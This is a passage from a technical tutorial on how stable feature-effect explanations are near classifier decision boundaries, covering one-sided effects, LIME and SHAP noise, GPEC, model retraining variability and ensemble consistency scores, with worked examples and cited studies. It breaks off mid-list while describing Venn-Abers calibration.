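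Like the whole-range index, one-sided joint indices measure the effect the other features can still have, not the effect of the feature itself. At TP4, the point near the surface of the ellipsoid, F2 scores 0.00 for both increases and decreases, although raising it is enough to change the class. Measuring the effect of raising or lowering the feature itself requires a one-sided stability index or the two forward marginal effects.

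### A test in log-odds

Recomputing both effects in log-odds separates the flattening of the logistic curve from other causes. If the effects are equal in size on that scale, the flattening explains the imbalance, but if they still differ, something else contributes. The same comparison works for the joint gaps. In the worked model, x2 can move the log-odds by 3 at every value of x1, so both one-sided indices would be 3 in log-odds. The difference between 0.576 and 0.355 therefore comes entirely from the flattening.

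| Example | Probability (increase, decrease) | Log-odds (increase, decrease) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked model at (0, 0), step of 0.5 | +0.222, −0.462 | +2.0, −2.0 |
| Rounded model at x1 = 0.08, step of 0.05 | +0.127, 0 | +0.8, 0 |
| Strip with a sparse upper side, step of 0.25 | −0.8, 0 | −4.4, 0 |
| Complementary log-log curve at p = 0.5, step of 1 in z | +0.348, −0.275 | +1.7, −1.2 |

The last row's curve is as smooth as the first row's, but it fails the test because log-odds are the wrong scale for it. On the curve's own scale, ln(−ln(1 − p)), the two steps are equal. If the model has a known link function between z and the probability, the analyst should use that function's scale. Trying several step sizes also helps, because two effects can match at one step by coincidence.

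The imbalance in probability can still matter when the effects are equal in log-odds. A lender who sets interest rates by predicted probability still faces a possible fall of 0.462 and a possible rise of only 0.222. The test shows only that the imbalance needs no special explanation, such as an edge or a gap in the data.

The test fails when scores are saturated, because analysts have to clip them before taking log-odds. In the worked model at x1 = 2.25, the true log-odds are 10, but Delaunay's limit of 0.9999 lowers them to 9.21. Raising x1 by 0.5 then has no effect, and lowering it by 0.5 reduces the log-odds by 1.21, although both true changes are 2. The test would wrongly indicate another cause. Rounding causes a similar problem, since a probability stored as 1.000 has no usable log-odds.

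Uncalibrated scores are a problem if the error distorts the log-odds nonlinearly. Suppose a random forest has learned the worked model, but averaging over its trees pulls every score towards 0.5, so that it returns 0.1 + 0.8·p instead of p. The effects at (0, 0) are then +1.06 and −1.55 in log-odds, and the test again suggests an edge or an interaction that does not exist. Training on the wrong class frequencies, by contrast, is harmless because it adds the same constant to all log-odds, which cancels out when the analyst takes differences.

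A score labelled "confidence" may not be the probability of a fixed class. Delaunay found that the software running seven language models computed this score by rescaling the highest class probability. With two classes, the formula is 2·max(p, 1 − p) − 1. In the worked model, it gives 0.46 at x1 = 0, 0.91 at x1 = 0.5 and 0.46 at x1 = −0.5. Decreasing x1 from 0 to −0.5 therefore appears to have no effect on this score, even though it reverses the class.

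### Reporting both directions

Averaging the two effects is the most common way to lose the imbalance between them. At (0, 0) their average size is 0.342, which is also what a central difference gives for one step. Writing the result as 0.731 ± 0.342 implies a range from 0.389 to 1.073. The upper end is impossible for a probability, and the lower end is well above the 0.269 that the model reaches.

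Averaging does more harm when both steps move the prediction the same way, which Barlow and colleagues call a "flipped" case. In the strip example, a step of 0.35 in either direction leaves the strip and lowers the probability by 0.8, so the central difference is zero even though both steps change the class. F2 at TP0 is also flipped, with a small fall on one side and a large one on the other. Barlow and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with more points and more data. Adding points takes little computation for a classifier, because each needs only one more run of the model.

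Positive and negative effects can also cancel out when averaged over many cases, as in the simulated data of Goldstein and colleagues. Scholbeck and colleagues advise against a single global average partly for this reason.

A tornado diagram draws a separate bar for each direction. If both bars start from the case's own prediction, unequal lengths reveal a non-linear effect, though equal lengths do not rule one out. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* is therefore slightly too harsh in saying that tornado diagrams cannot detect non-linear relationships, while spider diagrams, which plot more than two points per input, can.

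For the worked model, a two-sided report could look like this:

| | x1 lowered by up to 0.5 | x1 raised by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the end of the step | 0.269 | 0.953 |
| Effect on the probability | −0.462 | +0.222 |
| Effect on the log-odds | −2 | +2 |
| Distance to the flip | 0.25 | None in range |
| One-sided stability index | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| One-sided joint index, x2 within 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.355 |

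The column labels should give the direction of the change in the feature. Physicists label errors by the direction of the change in the result, so for a feature that lowers the probability, a "plus" error would come from a decrease in the feature. If there is room for only one number, the larger effect, with its direction, is more useful than the average.

To combine the effects of several features, a common practice is to add the squares of the upward errors and take the square root, then do the same for the downward errors. Barlow and colleagues show that this is wrong. By the central limit theorem, the total should become more symmetric as more independent errors are added, but this procedure keeps it equally lopsided. For two errors of +1.5 and −0.5 each, it gives +2.12 and −0.71. One of their models instead gives +1.93 and −0.97 and raises the central value by 0.41.

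In the worked model, the common practice produces an impossible result if x1 and x2 have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The separate upward effects are 0.222 and 0.193, which combine to 0.294 and put the upper limit at 1.025, above the maximum possible output of 1. The errors combine correctly in log-odds, where they give 1 ± 2.5. Converting both ends back gives a range from 0.182 to 0.971, which contains the model's output with a probability of 68%. For a model without such a scale, the Monte Carlo method can give this kind of range.

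The range can also be lopsided. Barlow and colleagues describe an instrument that tends to overestimate by much more than it underestimates, and point out that the true value can then be further below the reading than above it. If a sensor can read x1 up to 0.5 too high but only 0.1 too low, a reading of 0 means the true value lies between −0.5 and 0.1, a range that includes the boundary at −0.25. An analyst who copied the sensor's errors without reversing them would examine the range from −0.1 to 0.5 and find no change of class.

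## Separating the explainer's noise from the boundary's shape

ICE curves on a fixed grid and the stability index have no explainer noise, but attributions from LIME and SHAP usually have some. When an attribution changes near a decision boundary, an analyst has to find out whether the cause is explainer noise or a real difference in the model's behaviour between two inputs.

### How LIME and SHAP sample

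LIME approximates the model near one case with a linear formula. It makes many altered copies of the case by adding random noise to its features, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the case. The regression coefficients are the attributions. If the noise and the weights both follow normal curves and there are enough copies, each coefficient equals the model's average slope over the neighbourhood the copies cover.

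At (0, 0) in the worked model, a very narrow neighbourhood gives slopes of 0.786 for x1 and 0.590 for x2. A neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives smaller slopes, 0.50 and 0.37, because it includes flatter parts of the curve. The ratio between the two features stays at 4 to 3 at every width, so the width cannot change which feature ranks first here.

The neighbourhood width matters more when the boundary has several parts. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a band of class 1 lies between two regions of class 0 and only one feature matters. LIME's coefficients for widths of 1 and 2 were similar well inside class 0 but differed considerably near the edges of the band.

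The strip model from the previous section shows the same effect in numbers. It gives a probability of 0.9 for x1 between −0.3 and 0.3, and 0.1 everywhere else.

| Neighbourhood width (standard deviation) | LIME slope at x1 = 0 | LIME slope at x1 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −1.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.24 |

The table assumes unlimited samples, so none of these differences is noise. At x1 = 0.2, the narrowest neighbourhood does not reach the edge at 0.3, the middle one does, and the widest includes both edges, whose effects partly cancel. At x1 = 0 the effects cancel completely, so LIME assigns x1 an effect of zero even though moving it by 0.31 in either direction changes the class.

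SHAP estimates Shapley values. It compares the model's output with and without knowledge of a feature, and averages the difference over all subsets of the other features. A model cannot run with missing values, so SHAP fills in the unknown features from a sample of background rows. The choice of rows is one source of noise, and the choice of subsets is another when there are too many to try. For example, 16 features have 65,536 subsets.

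With two features there are only four subsets, so the choice of background rows is the only source of noise. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With a very large background sample, the attributions at (0, 0) are 0.063 for x1 and 0.040 for x2. Both are small because SHAP compares the case with the background, and this case is at the background mean. With 100 random rows, the gap of 0.023 between them has a standard deviation of 0.039 across runs, and x2 ranks above x1 in about 28% of runs, compared with about 1% with 1,600 rows.

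### How often the leading feature changes

Hwang and colleagues measured this noise on four data sets: census records for predicting income, medical records for predicting diabetes, and two sets of credit records (German Credit and Give Me Some Credit). On each, they trained single decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network. They explained every test case five times with 100 background rows, the number commonly used in SHAP's tutorials. They use the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases that have several valid but different explanations.

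The table shows how often the leading feature changed for one of the neural networks, FT-Transformer, when the trained model stayed the same.

| Data set | Test cases | Cases where the five runs disagreed | Pairs of runs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

A method that picks background rows to represent the whole data set lowered the last figure from 42.9% to 32.0% but slightly raised the other two in that column. Using more background rows also helped. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs whose top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600.

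On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows as the background reduced the disagreement to practically zero, because the method could also try every subset of the eight features, leaving nothing to sample. On German Credit, where the computing budget allowed only 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets, 9–13% of pairs from the neural networks still had different top three features with the full background.

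Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Replacing the background with 100 typical points found by clustering made the runs much more alike, but on Give Me Some Credit, 78–90% of the resulting explanations had a different top three from the explanation based on the full background. With the clustered points, SHAP consistently estimates a slightly different quantity.

Hwang and colleagues also compared the disagreement with random baselines. The baseline for ranks slightly shuffles one shared order of features, and the baseline for distances randomly splits a total attribution of 0.4 among the features. Practically no pair of runs disagreed more than the baseline when disagreement was measured by distance, but between 24% and 49% of pairs did for FT-Transformer, depending on the data set, when it was measured by the top three features. The researchers conclude that distances make attributions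 look more stable than they are.

The contrast comes partly from the baselines. The baseline for the top three features is so strict that one replaced feature is enough to exceed it. The baseline for distance is very lenient. On Give Me Some Credit, the formula puts it at 0.125 or more, while the sampled explanations were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation computed with the full background. The raw counts for the leading feature don't depend on a baseline and are better evidence.

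### Confident predictions with unstable explanations

The refused loan from the first section, where two runs shared none of their top three features, was a confident prediction, with a 0.94 probability of bad credit. Over five runs, the attribution for the applicant's existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank ranged from 2nd to 11th. No feature ranked in the top three in four or more of those runs. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant in the same data had three features that did.

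Hwang and colleagues tested whether confidence matters in general by comparing predictions of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, as one might expect near the boundary. But confident predictions also had explanations whose rankings varied at least as much as the random baseline. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations for confident predictions were less stable than those for uncertain ones for several types of model, possibly because all the attributions were small and close together, so a little noise was enough to reorder them.

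The worked model supports this reading. At (1, 0), where p = 0.993, x1 ranks first in practically every run with 100 rows, because only x1 is unusual. At (0, 0), it often doesn't. The ranking depends on how large the gap between the attributions is relative to the noise, and a large margin doesn't guarantee a large gap.

### Uncertainty from the boundary's shape

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP add error bars to attributions by replacing the regression inside LIME or KernelSHAP with a Bayesian one, which returns a probability distribution for each coefficient. The resulting interval narrows as the number of samples grows. For the strip model at x1 = 0.2, BayesLIME's interval would narrow around −1.94 for a neighbourhood width of 0.1 and around −0.24 for a width of 0.5. A reader could not tell from either interval that a nearby case has a very different slope.

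Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, proposed a measure that includes the boundary's shape, Gaussian Process Explanation Uncertainty (GPEC). They imagine two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who get the same prediction. If the boundary near them is winding, the leading feature may be cholesterol for one and sodium for the other. One patient's explanation then says little about the other's. GPEC turns this idea into a similarity between cases:

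1. Find a set of points m₁, m₂, … on the decision boundary.
2. Measure the distance d between each pair along the boundary. In practice, the method links neighbouring boundary points into a network and takes the shortest path through it.
3. Set the similarity of two boundary points to exp(−λ·d), where λ controls how fast it falls with distance.
4. For each case x, give every boundary point a weight proportional to exp(−ρ·‖x − m‖²), so that nearby points count most. The weights sum to 1, and a larger ρ concentrates them on the nearest points.
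5. Set the similarity of two cases to the weighted average over all pairs of boundary points:

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ(x) · wⱼ(x′) · exp(−λ·d(mᵢ, mⱼ))

The distance between two cases along the boundary equals the straight-line distance if the boundary is straight, but it is longer if the boundary winds, so the cases are treated as less similar.

GPEC then uses Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts an unknown function at a new point from its values at similar points and gives a variance for the prediction. Here the unknown function is one feature's attribution, and the known values are explanations that the analyst has already computed for N cases. The variance for a new case x is

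V(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

where k is the list of similarities between x and the N cases, K is the table of similarities among those cases, σ² is the noise variance of their explanations and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty without any known explanations, and the second is the amount that the known explanations remove.

Setting σ² to zero leaves the variance that comes from the boundary's shape and the distance to the known cases. The increase in variance when σ² takes its real value comes from explainer noise. An analyst can get σ² by rerunning the explainer or from the intervals that BayesLIME or BayesSHAP produces.

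One known explanation is enough to show how the parts of the formula behave. Suppose the known case and the new one both lie on the boundary, ρ is so large that each depends only on its own boundary point, and λ = 1. The formula then reduces to V = 1 − exp(−2d) / (1 + σ²).

| Boundary between the cases | Distance along it | V without noise | V with σ² = 0.25 | Part due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
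| Straight | 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.074 |
| Winding | 1.5 | 0.950 | 0.960 | 0.010 |

The two cases are equally far apart in both rows, but the winding boundary raises the uncertainty from 0.632 to 0.950. It also shrinks the part of the uncertainty due to noise, because a neighbour on the far side of a winding stretch provides little information even when its explanation is exact. GPEC's noise part is therefore a poor measure of explainer noise on its own. Rerunning the explainer measures that noise more directly.

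The attributions do not appear in the formula. With a noiseless explainer, every feature of a case gets the same uncertainty, whether or not it affects the model's output. An explainer that returned the same numbers for every case would get the same uncertainty as an accurate one. The formula also does not depend on how steeply the probability changes. Multiplying all three numbers in the worked model's formula for z by ten leaves the boundary where it was, so GPEC's boundary part would not change, although the ICE curve would be ten times as steep where it crosses the boundary. GPEC and the stability index measure different properties of a boundary, so one cannot replace the other.

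### What the tests of GPEC show

The complexity of a boundary is hard to measure, so Hill and colleagues varied it indirectly. They trained XGBoost models with increasingly large penalties on the number of leaves in each tree, which should simplify the boundary. The table gives the average uncertainty on German Credit.

| Method | Penalty 0 | Penalty 5 | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPEC | 2.665 | 1.747 | 0.250 |
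| BayesLIME | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| BayesSHAP | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The methods use different scales, so only their trends are comparable. GPEC's uncertainty estimate fell by 91%, BayesLIME's by 47% and BayesSHAP's hardly at all. GPEC's estimate fell less in other tests, from 1.573 to 1.158 on census data and from 0.029 to 0.028 for an image classifier as the penalty on its weights increased.

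This is evidence that GPEC responds to complexity, as its inventors intended. The experiments don't show whether explanations with a high GPEC value are more often wrong, because none of them compares GPEC values with errors measured against known correct explanations.

GPEC also depends on λ and ρ. Hill and colleagues mostly used λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, but lowered ρ to 0.01 or 0.05 for images. Some values of λ can't be used because they make the similarities inconsistent with a Gaussian process. The researchers also state a theorem that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers the similarity between cases, but they prove it only for sufficiently small ρ.

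Finding the boundary points took 22 minutes for German Credit, 36 for the census data and 220 for the image classifier. After that, GPEC needed only 0.11 seconds for 100 census cases, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. The initial time is worth spending when thousands of decisions need explaining, but not when an analyst will examine the model only once.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent measure that needs no boundary points. It is 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the attributions after small changes to the input, the features or the model. This is much simpler to compute, but it depends on the scale of the attributions. If two explanations are 0.1 apart on the probability scale, the index is 0.91, even if they share no leading feature. When the input changes and the explainer is random, Δ also mixes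 explainer noise with real differences in the model.

### Boundary points at similar distances

The boundary's shape can itself make an explainer noisier. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, reran LIME and KernelSHAP on 1,000 cases from each of two data sets, one on diabetes and one artificial. LIME's explanations stayed almost the same across runs for some cases and varied a lot for others. The nearest boundary point influenced LIME's attributions most, and a leading cause of high variation was having several boundary points at about the same distance. Each run then happens to sample different parts of the boundary, which have different slopes.

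They turned this into a rule that an explanation should be stable if the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% further away than the nearest. They report that 89.2% of the cases that met the rule were stable, and that these made up 95.1% of all stable cases. Their published table instead gives averages of about 92% and 91%, which is still good for such a simple rule.

The rule is awkward to apply because a boundary is continuous. In the worked model, the boundary point nearest to (0, 0) is (−0.16, −0.12), at a distance of 0.2. Every boundary point within 0.064 of it is less than 5% farther from (0, 0). So whether there is a "second-nearest" point at a different distance depends on how the search separates points.

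The same problem affects their measure of model complexity, the average number of boundary points within 5% of the nearest distance. On the diabetes data, this number was 3.67 for logistic regression, whose boundary is flat, and 29.8 for the most complex model. Points on one flat piece all have the same slope, so they should not make LIME noisier. Counting only points where the boundary runs in a clearly different direction would fit the researchers' explanation better.

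### Whether the sign holds

The sign of an attribution matters more than its size to someone who wants to know whether a higher income would help an application. The sign-agreement rate is the share of reruns in which the attribution has a given sign. Dhurandhar and colleagues use a related measure called unidirectionality. It codes each sign as +1 or −1, takes the absolute value of the average for each feature, and then averages over the features. A feature whose attribution is positive in four runs out of five scores 0.6.

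With few runs, this measure overstates how consistent the sign is. If the sign were a coin toss, five runs would still give 0.375 on average, because an odd number of signs can't fully cancel. The sign-agreement rate has the same problem if the analyst picks the majority sign after seeing the runs, so it is better to fix the sign in advance.

The formula Jin and colleagues use for the stability rate also gives the number of runs needed here. To estimate the rate with an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, an analyst needs ln(40) / (2 × 0.1²), or 185 independent runs. With five runs, the error could be as large as 0.61, which is too large to be useful. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on one graphics processor to produce one set of explanations for the 9,000 borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, or about 9.6 seconds per borrower. At that speed, 185 runs take about half an hour for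 a single borrower.

The runs must also be independent. In *Signed Evidence Flow*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) sort attributions into evidence for and against a prediction, and they treat such bounds as approximations when the draws depend on one another. Runs that share background rows are not independent, and neither are the ten pairs that can be formed from five runs.

A low rate doesn't always indicate a fault. In the middle of the strip model, the true slope is zero, so each sign comes up in about half the runs. The size of the attribution should therefore appear next to the rate.

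### When an unstable explanation is accurate

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) argue in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that an unstable explanation is not always a failure of the explainer. They draw three neighbouring points with very different counterfactual explanations. Two of the explanations differ because their points are close to different parts of the boundary, and the third differs because the classifier is irregular near its point. In both situations, the explainer may be describing the model correctly. They add that an explainer that gives the same answer for every case would be perfectly stable, even if that answer were wrong.

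The objection is valid for comparisons between different inputs, but not for the reruns by Hwang and colleagues, who kept the model and the input fixed. The boundary could not have moved between those runs, so all of the variation came from the explainer.

It does apply to methods that stabilise explanations by smoothing them. LINEX, the method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, draws two or more samples from the neighbourhood and fits a linear formula to each, under constraints that make the samples compete. With two samples, the theory predicts that a feature's final attribution will be zero if the two fits give it opposite signs, and the smaller of the two values if the signs agree.

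In one example from the LINEX paper, the model's output near the case being explained rises sharply and then falls gently along one feature. The feature's coefficient was −0.033 in a narrow neighbourhood and 0.084 in a wide one. Pooling both samples, as LIME would, gave 0.029, while LINEX gave 0. On a small data set of iris flowers, the explanations of neighbouring cases differed by an average of 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX.

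Near the boundary, this caution can make LINEX miss the pixels to which the model is most sensitive. The researchers took six images of clothing that appeared to lie close to a class boundary and blanked out the 15% of pixels that each method ranked highest. The predicted class changed for all six images with MeLIME, a variant of LIME that samples more realistic neighbours, but for none with LINEX. The researchers describe such failures as rare, and over the whole test LINEX picked the more influential pixels.

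LINEX suits a bank that wants to give similar applicants consistent advice. It is a poor choice for someone looking for the boundary, who needs to see features whose effects reverse close to the case.

### Rerunning first, then moving the input

An analyst can measure the two causes separately, first by rerunning the explainer with different random seeds while keeping the model, the case and all other settings fixed. Any variation in the results is explainer noise, and it should halve when the number of samples quadruples. Reusing one seed hides this noise because it repeats the same random draw. The seed also may not control all the randomness. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed did not affect which subsets it chose when there were too many to try them all.

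The second step is to move the input within the stability range and rerun the explainer several times at each new position. The table shows both steps for LIME on the strip model, with a neighbourhood width of 0.1.

| x1 | Average slope | Standard deviation between reruns, 200 samples | Standard deviation between reruns, 3,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −1.04 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | −1.94 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
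| 0.25 | −2.82 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Moving x1 by 0.05 changes the slope by about 0.9, over four times the noise with 200 samples. Extra samples reduce the noise but leave the change in the average slope as it is. To put a number on the real differences, the analyst can subtract the noise that remains in the averages:

variance from moving the input ≈ variance of the averages − (variance between reruns) / R

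where R is the number of reruns at each position. In this example, the variance from moving the input is 0.79 and the variance between reruns is 0.04, so about 95% of the total comes from the move. With only one run at each position, the analyst could not have told the two apart.

The change still depends on the neighbourhood width. With a width of 0.5, the average slopes at the same three positions range only from −0.18 to −0.29. Repeating the second step with another width shows how much of the change comes from the width.

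Neither step would expose an explainer that gives the same answer everywhere, since it would show no noise and no change, but the ICE curve would. For the strip model, the curve shows the nearest edge 0.15 from the first position and 0.05 from the last. A constant slope would therefore be wrong, and a slope that grows as the case approaches the edge is a fair description of the model.

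## Adding the uncertainty of the trained model

Rerunning an explainer doesn't change the model, and the stability and joint indices also describe a single fitted model. These indices are calculated as if the boundary at x1 = −0.25 were exact, but the model's coefficients come from one training run on one sample. Another run could have produced an equally accurate model with a slightly different boundary, which is known as model multiplicity.

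### How retraining moves the boundary

Retraining a model with a new random seed can change a neural network's starting weights, the order in which it processes the training cases, or the random choices behind each tree in a random forest. A new seed or a new training sample can shift the decision boundary, and a small shift changes the predicted class only of the cases the boundary passes over.

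Suppose the probabilities that retrained models assign to a case follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08. If their mean is 0.55, the threshold of 0.5 lies 0.625 standard deviations below it, and about 27% of the models label the case negative. If the mean is 0.80, the threshold lies 3.75 standard deviations below it, and about 0.01% of the models label the case negative.

In the worked model, the probability is 0.55 at (−0.2, 0) and 0.80 at (0.1, 0). The real contrast between them would probably be larger, because an intercept change that moves the first probability by 0.08 moves the second by only about 0.05.

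Retraining also weakens an earlier conclusion. Lowering x1 by 0.2 from (0, 0) did not change the class, because the probability fell only to 0.55. Given this spread between models, the class stays the same in only 73% of them.

### Recomputing the effect in each model

An analyst can measure this uncertainty as follows:

1. Decide whether to vary the seed, the training data or both. With only one data set, new samples can come from drawing its cases at random with replacement.
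2. Train B models, repeating every step of the original training, and drop any that are clearly less accurate than the rest.
3. In each model, compute the effect of raising the feature and the effect of lowering it, using the same steps every time.
4. For each direction, report the interval that contains the middle 95% of the effects, the share of models that agree on the effect's sign, and the share that agree on the class after the step.

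The table applies this to the worked model under the assumption that only the intercept varies between models, with a standard deviation of 0.32. This variation produces the spread of 0.08 at (−0.2, 0).

| Change in x1 from (0, 0) | Original effect | Middle 95% of models | Same sign as original | Same class after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.181 | −0.197 to −0.140 | 100% | 73% |
| +0.2 | +0.127 | +0.083 to +0.171 | 100% | 100% |

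Lowering x1 reduces the probability by a similar amount across the models, but it changes the class in only some of them. A feature's effect can also vary between models while the class stays the same. If a weak feature has an average coefficient of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its coefficient is negative in 16% of models. But for a case with a probability of 0.95, small changes in that feature would leave the class the same in nearly all models.

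The analyst should subtract the two predictions within each model before summarising across models. In this example, the standard deviation across models is 0.063 before the decrease and 0.079 after it. The standard deviation of the effect is about 0.016, because models with a high prediction before the decrease also have a high one after it. Treating the two predictions as independent would give 0.10.

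Averaging the models' curves first can also mislead. Suppose that, as x1 decreases, the prediction drops from 0.9 to 0.1 at x1 = −0.1 in half of a set of tree models and at x1 = −0.3 in the other half. Lowering x1 from 0 to −0.2 changes the prediction by −0.8 in the first half and not at all in the second. The averaged curve shows a change of −0.4, which no model produces.

The number of models limits how precisely the analyst can estimate the agreement rates. A flip rate of 27% has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points with 100 models and about 10 points with 20. If none of 100 models changes the class, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that the flip rate is below 3%, so 100 models are too few to confirm a rate as low as 0.01%.

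### Unstable risk estimates for patients

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each type of model 100 times and compared its predictions for the same 10,000 test cases. In one set of runs they drew new training data each time, and in another they changed only the seed. They used training sets of 500 and 5,000 cases.

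Their simulated data had five features, three of which affected the outcome. The decision threshold was about 0.53. The models ranged from a logistic regression with six parameters to a neural network with 33,841. When the models were repeatedly trained on new data, their average accuracy was between 72.4% and 73.8% for 500 cases and between 74.0% and 74.1% for 5,000, so the usual measures gave little reason to prefer one model over another.

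The researchers measured the spread in each person's predicted risk as the width of the middle 95% of the 100 predictions. The table gives the average width in percentage points for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

| Model | New data, 500 cases | New seed only, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed only, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
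| Network with one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

The standard deviation of 0.08 in the worked example corresponds to a width of 31 points, so it is realistic for a model trained on 500 cases.

In Miller and Blume's results for the larger network, the width from new seeds was 28% of the width from new data with 500 cases, and 60% with 5,000. These figures only partly support their conclusion that changing the seed alone can cause about as much variation as changing the training data. Changing the seed is not enough to capture the variation from new data. It had no effect on the logistic regression, whose fitting method involves no randomness, but new data changed that model's predictions considerably.

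Ten times as much data reduced the widths from new data by a factor of 3.0 to 3.2, close to the square root of ten, the factor by which sampling error usually shrinks. The variation from seeds fell by only about a third.

The researchers also computed a decision flip rate, the share of *pairs* of models that disagree on a person's class. If a share q of the models gives the minority class, about 2q(1 − q) of the pairs disagree, so the 27% in the worked example corresponds to a flip rate of 39%. With 100 models, the flip rate cannot exceed 51%, so a value of 40% is close to the maximum.

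With 500 training cases and new data each time, the larger network's flip rate was 40% for true risks between 40% and 50%. It was 13% for risks between 30% and 40%, and 2% for those between 20% and 30%. With 5,000 cases, these rates fell to 16%, 0.1% and zero.

Predictions can vary widely without changing the decision. Miller and Blume repeated the study on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attacks, in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The decision threshold was also about 7%. The networks' predictions varied most for patients at high risk, but these patients were so far above the threshold that their classification often stayed the same.

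### Errors that all the models share

Retraining shows how much the result depends on the seed and the sample, but it cannot reveal an error that every model makes. If the worked model had learned the wrong class frequencies from a balanced training set, as in the first section's example, every retrained model would give (0, 0) a probability near 0.73 instead of 0.23, and training more models would only make the wrong value look more certain.

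The same is true of systematic errors in the recorded classes, a missing important feature, or a population that has changed since data collection. A model that is too simple can also be wrong in the same way every time. Miller and Blume mention this as a possible drawback of the logistic regression's greater stability.

### A score that combines margin and local variability

A case can also be fragile because the predictions change quickly around it, even if all the models agree on the case itself. In September 2026, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, proposed a score that includes both the margin and this local change:

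c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ)|

Here fₖ(x) is model k's predicted probability for case x, and f̄(x) is the average over M models. The vⱼ are S random points at a fixed distance σ from the case. The first term is the margin of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average change between the case and the nearby points, over all models and points.

The table gives approximate scores in the worked model for σ = 0.1, assuming the retrained models agree with the original on average and have similar slopes.

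| Case | Margin | Average local change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0) | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| (0, 0) | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A negative score means the typical local change is larger than the margin. A change away from the boundary lowers the score as much as a change towards it.

The formula does not directly measure how much the models disagree. If all the models give a case a probability of 0.7 and their predictions are constant nearby, the score is 0.2. If half of them instead gave 0.95 and half gave 0.45, the average and the score would be the same, although half the models would predict the other class. An analyst should therefore report both the score and the share of models that agree on the class.

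The guarantee excludes large disagreements by assumption. It requires the following:

- The M models are independent random draws from the same set of similarly accurate models.
- Every model in that set gives the case a probability within ε₂ of the set's average.
- No model's prediction changes by more than ησ between the case and a point at distance σ, where η limits how steep the models can be.
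- The case scores at least β when the score uses the whole set.

Under these conditions, the score from M models and S nearby points is at least β − ε₁ with a probability of at least

1 − 2·exp(−Mε₁² / 8ε₂²) − 2·exp(−Sε₁² / 8η²σ²) − 2·exp(−Mε₁² / 8η²σ²)

where ε₁ is the shortfall the analyst will tolerate. More models and more nearby points both raise this probability. For a case that does not meet the conditions, the theorem is inconclusive. It does not show that the prediction is unstable.

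The bound is too loose for choosing how many models to train. If all the models are within 0.08 of the average and the tolerance is 0.01, it takes about 1,900 models to reduce the first subtracted term to 0.05. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative, and they tested much smaller groups of models.

In one test, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. They kept 100 versions whose error rates were within 3 percentage points of the best. Cases with a score below a chosen threshold went to a human reviewer, and the researchers counted how many of the wrong predictions escaped review. (One formula in their text reverses this rule, but their algorithm has it right.)

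With a single model, about 40% of the errors escaped review. This fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100. The first ten models gave most of the improvement. In the errors that still escaped, the averaged prediction was wrong but had a high score. The researchers warn that models can agree and all be wrong.

### Intervals from calibrated explanations

Training many models may take too long. *Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that computes an interval for a feature effect using only one trained model and a separate set of labelled cases, called the calibration set.

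The method relies on Venn-Abers calibration, which Vovk and Petej (2012) introduced in *Venn-Abers Predictors*. It turns a model's score for a new case into two probabilities:

1. Add the new case to the calibration set with the label 0. Fit a step function that never decreases as the score rises, with each step at the share of positive cases it covers. The value at the new case's score is p₀.
2. Repeat this with the label 1 to get p₁.
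3. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁. If a single number is necessary, use p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

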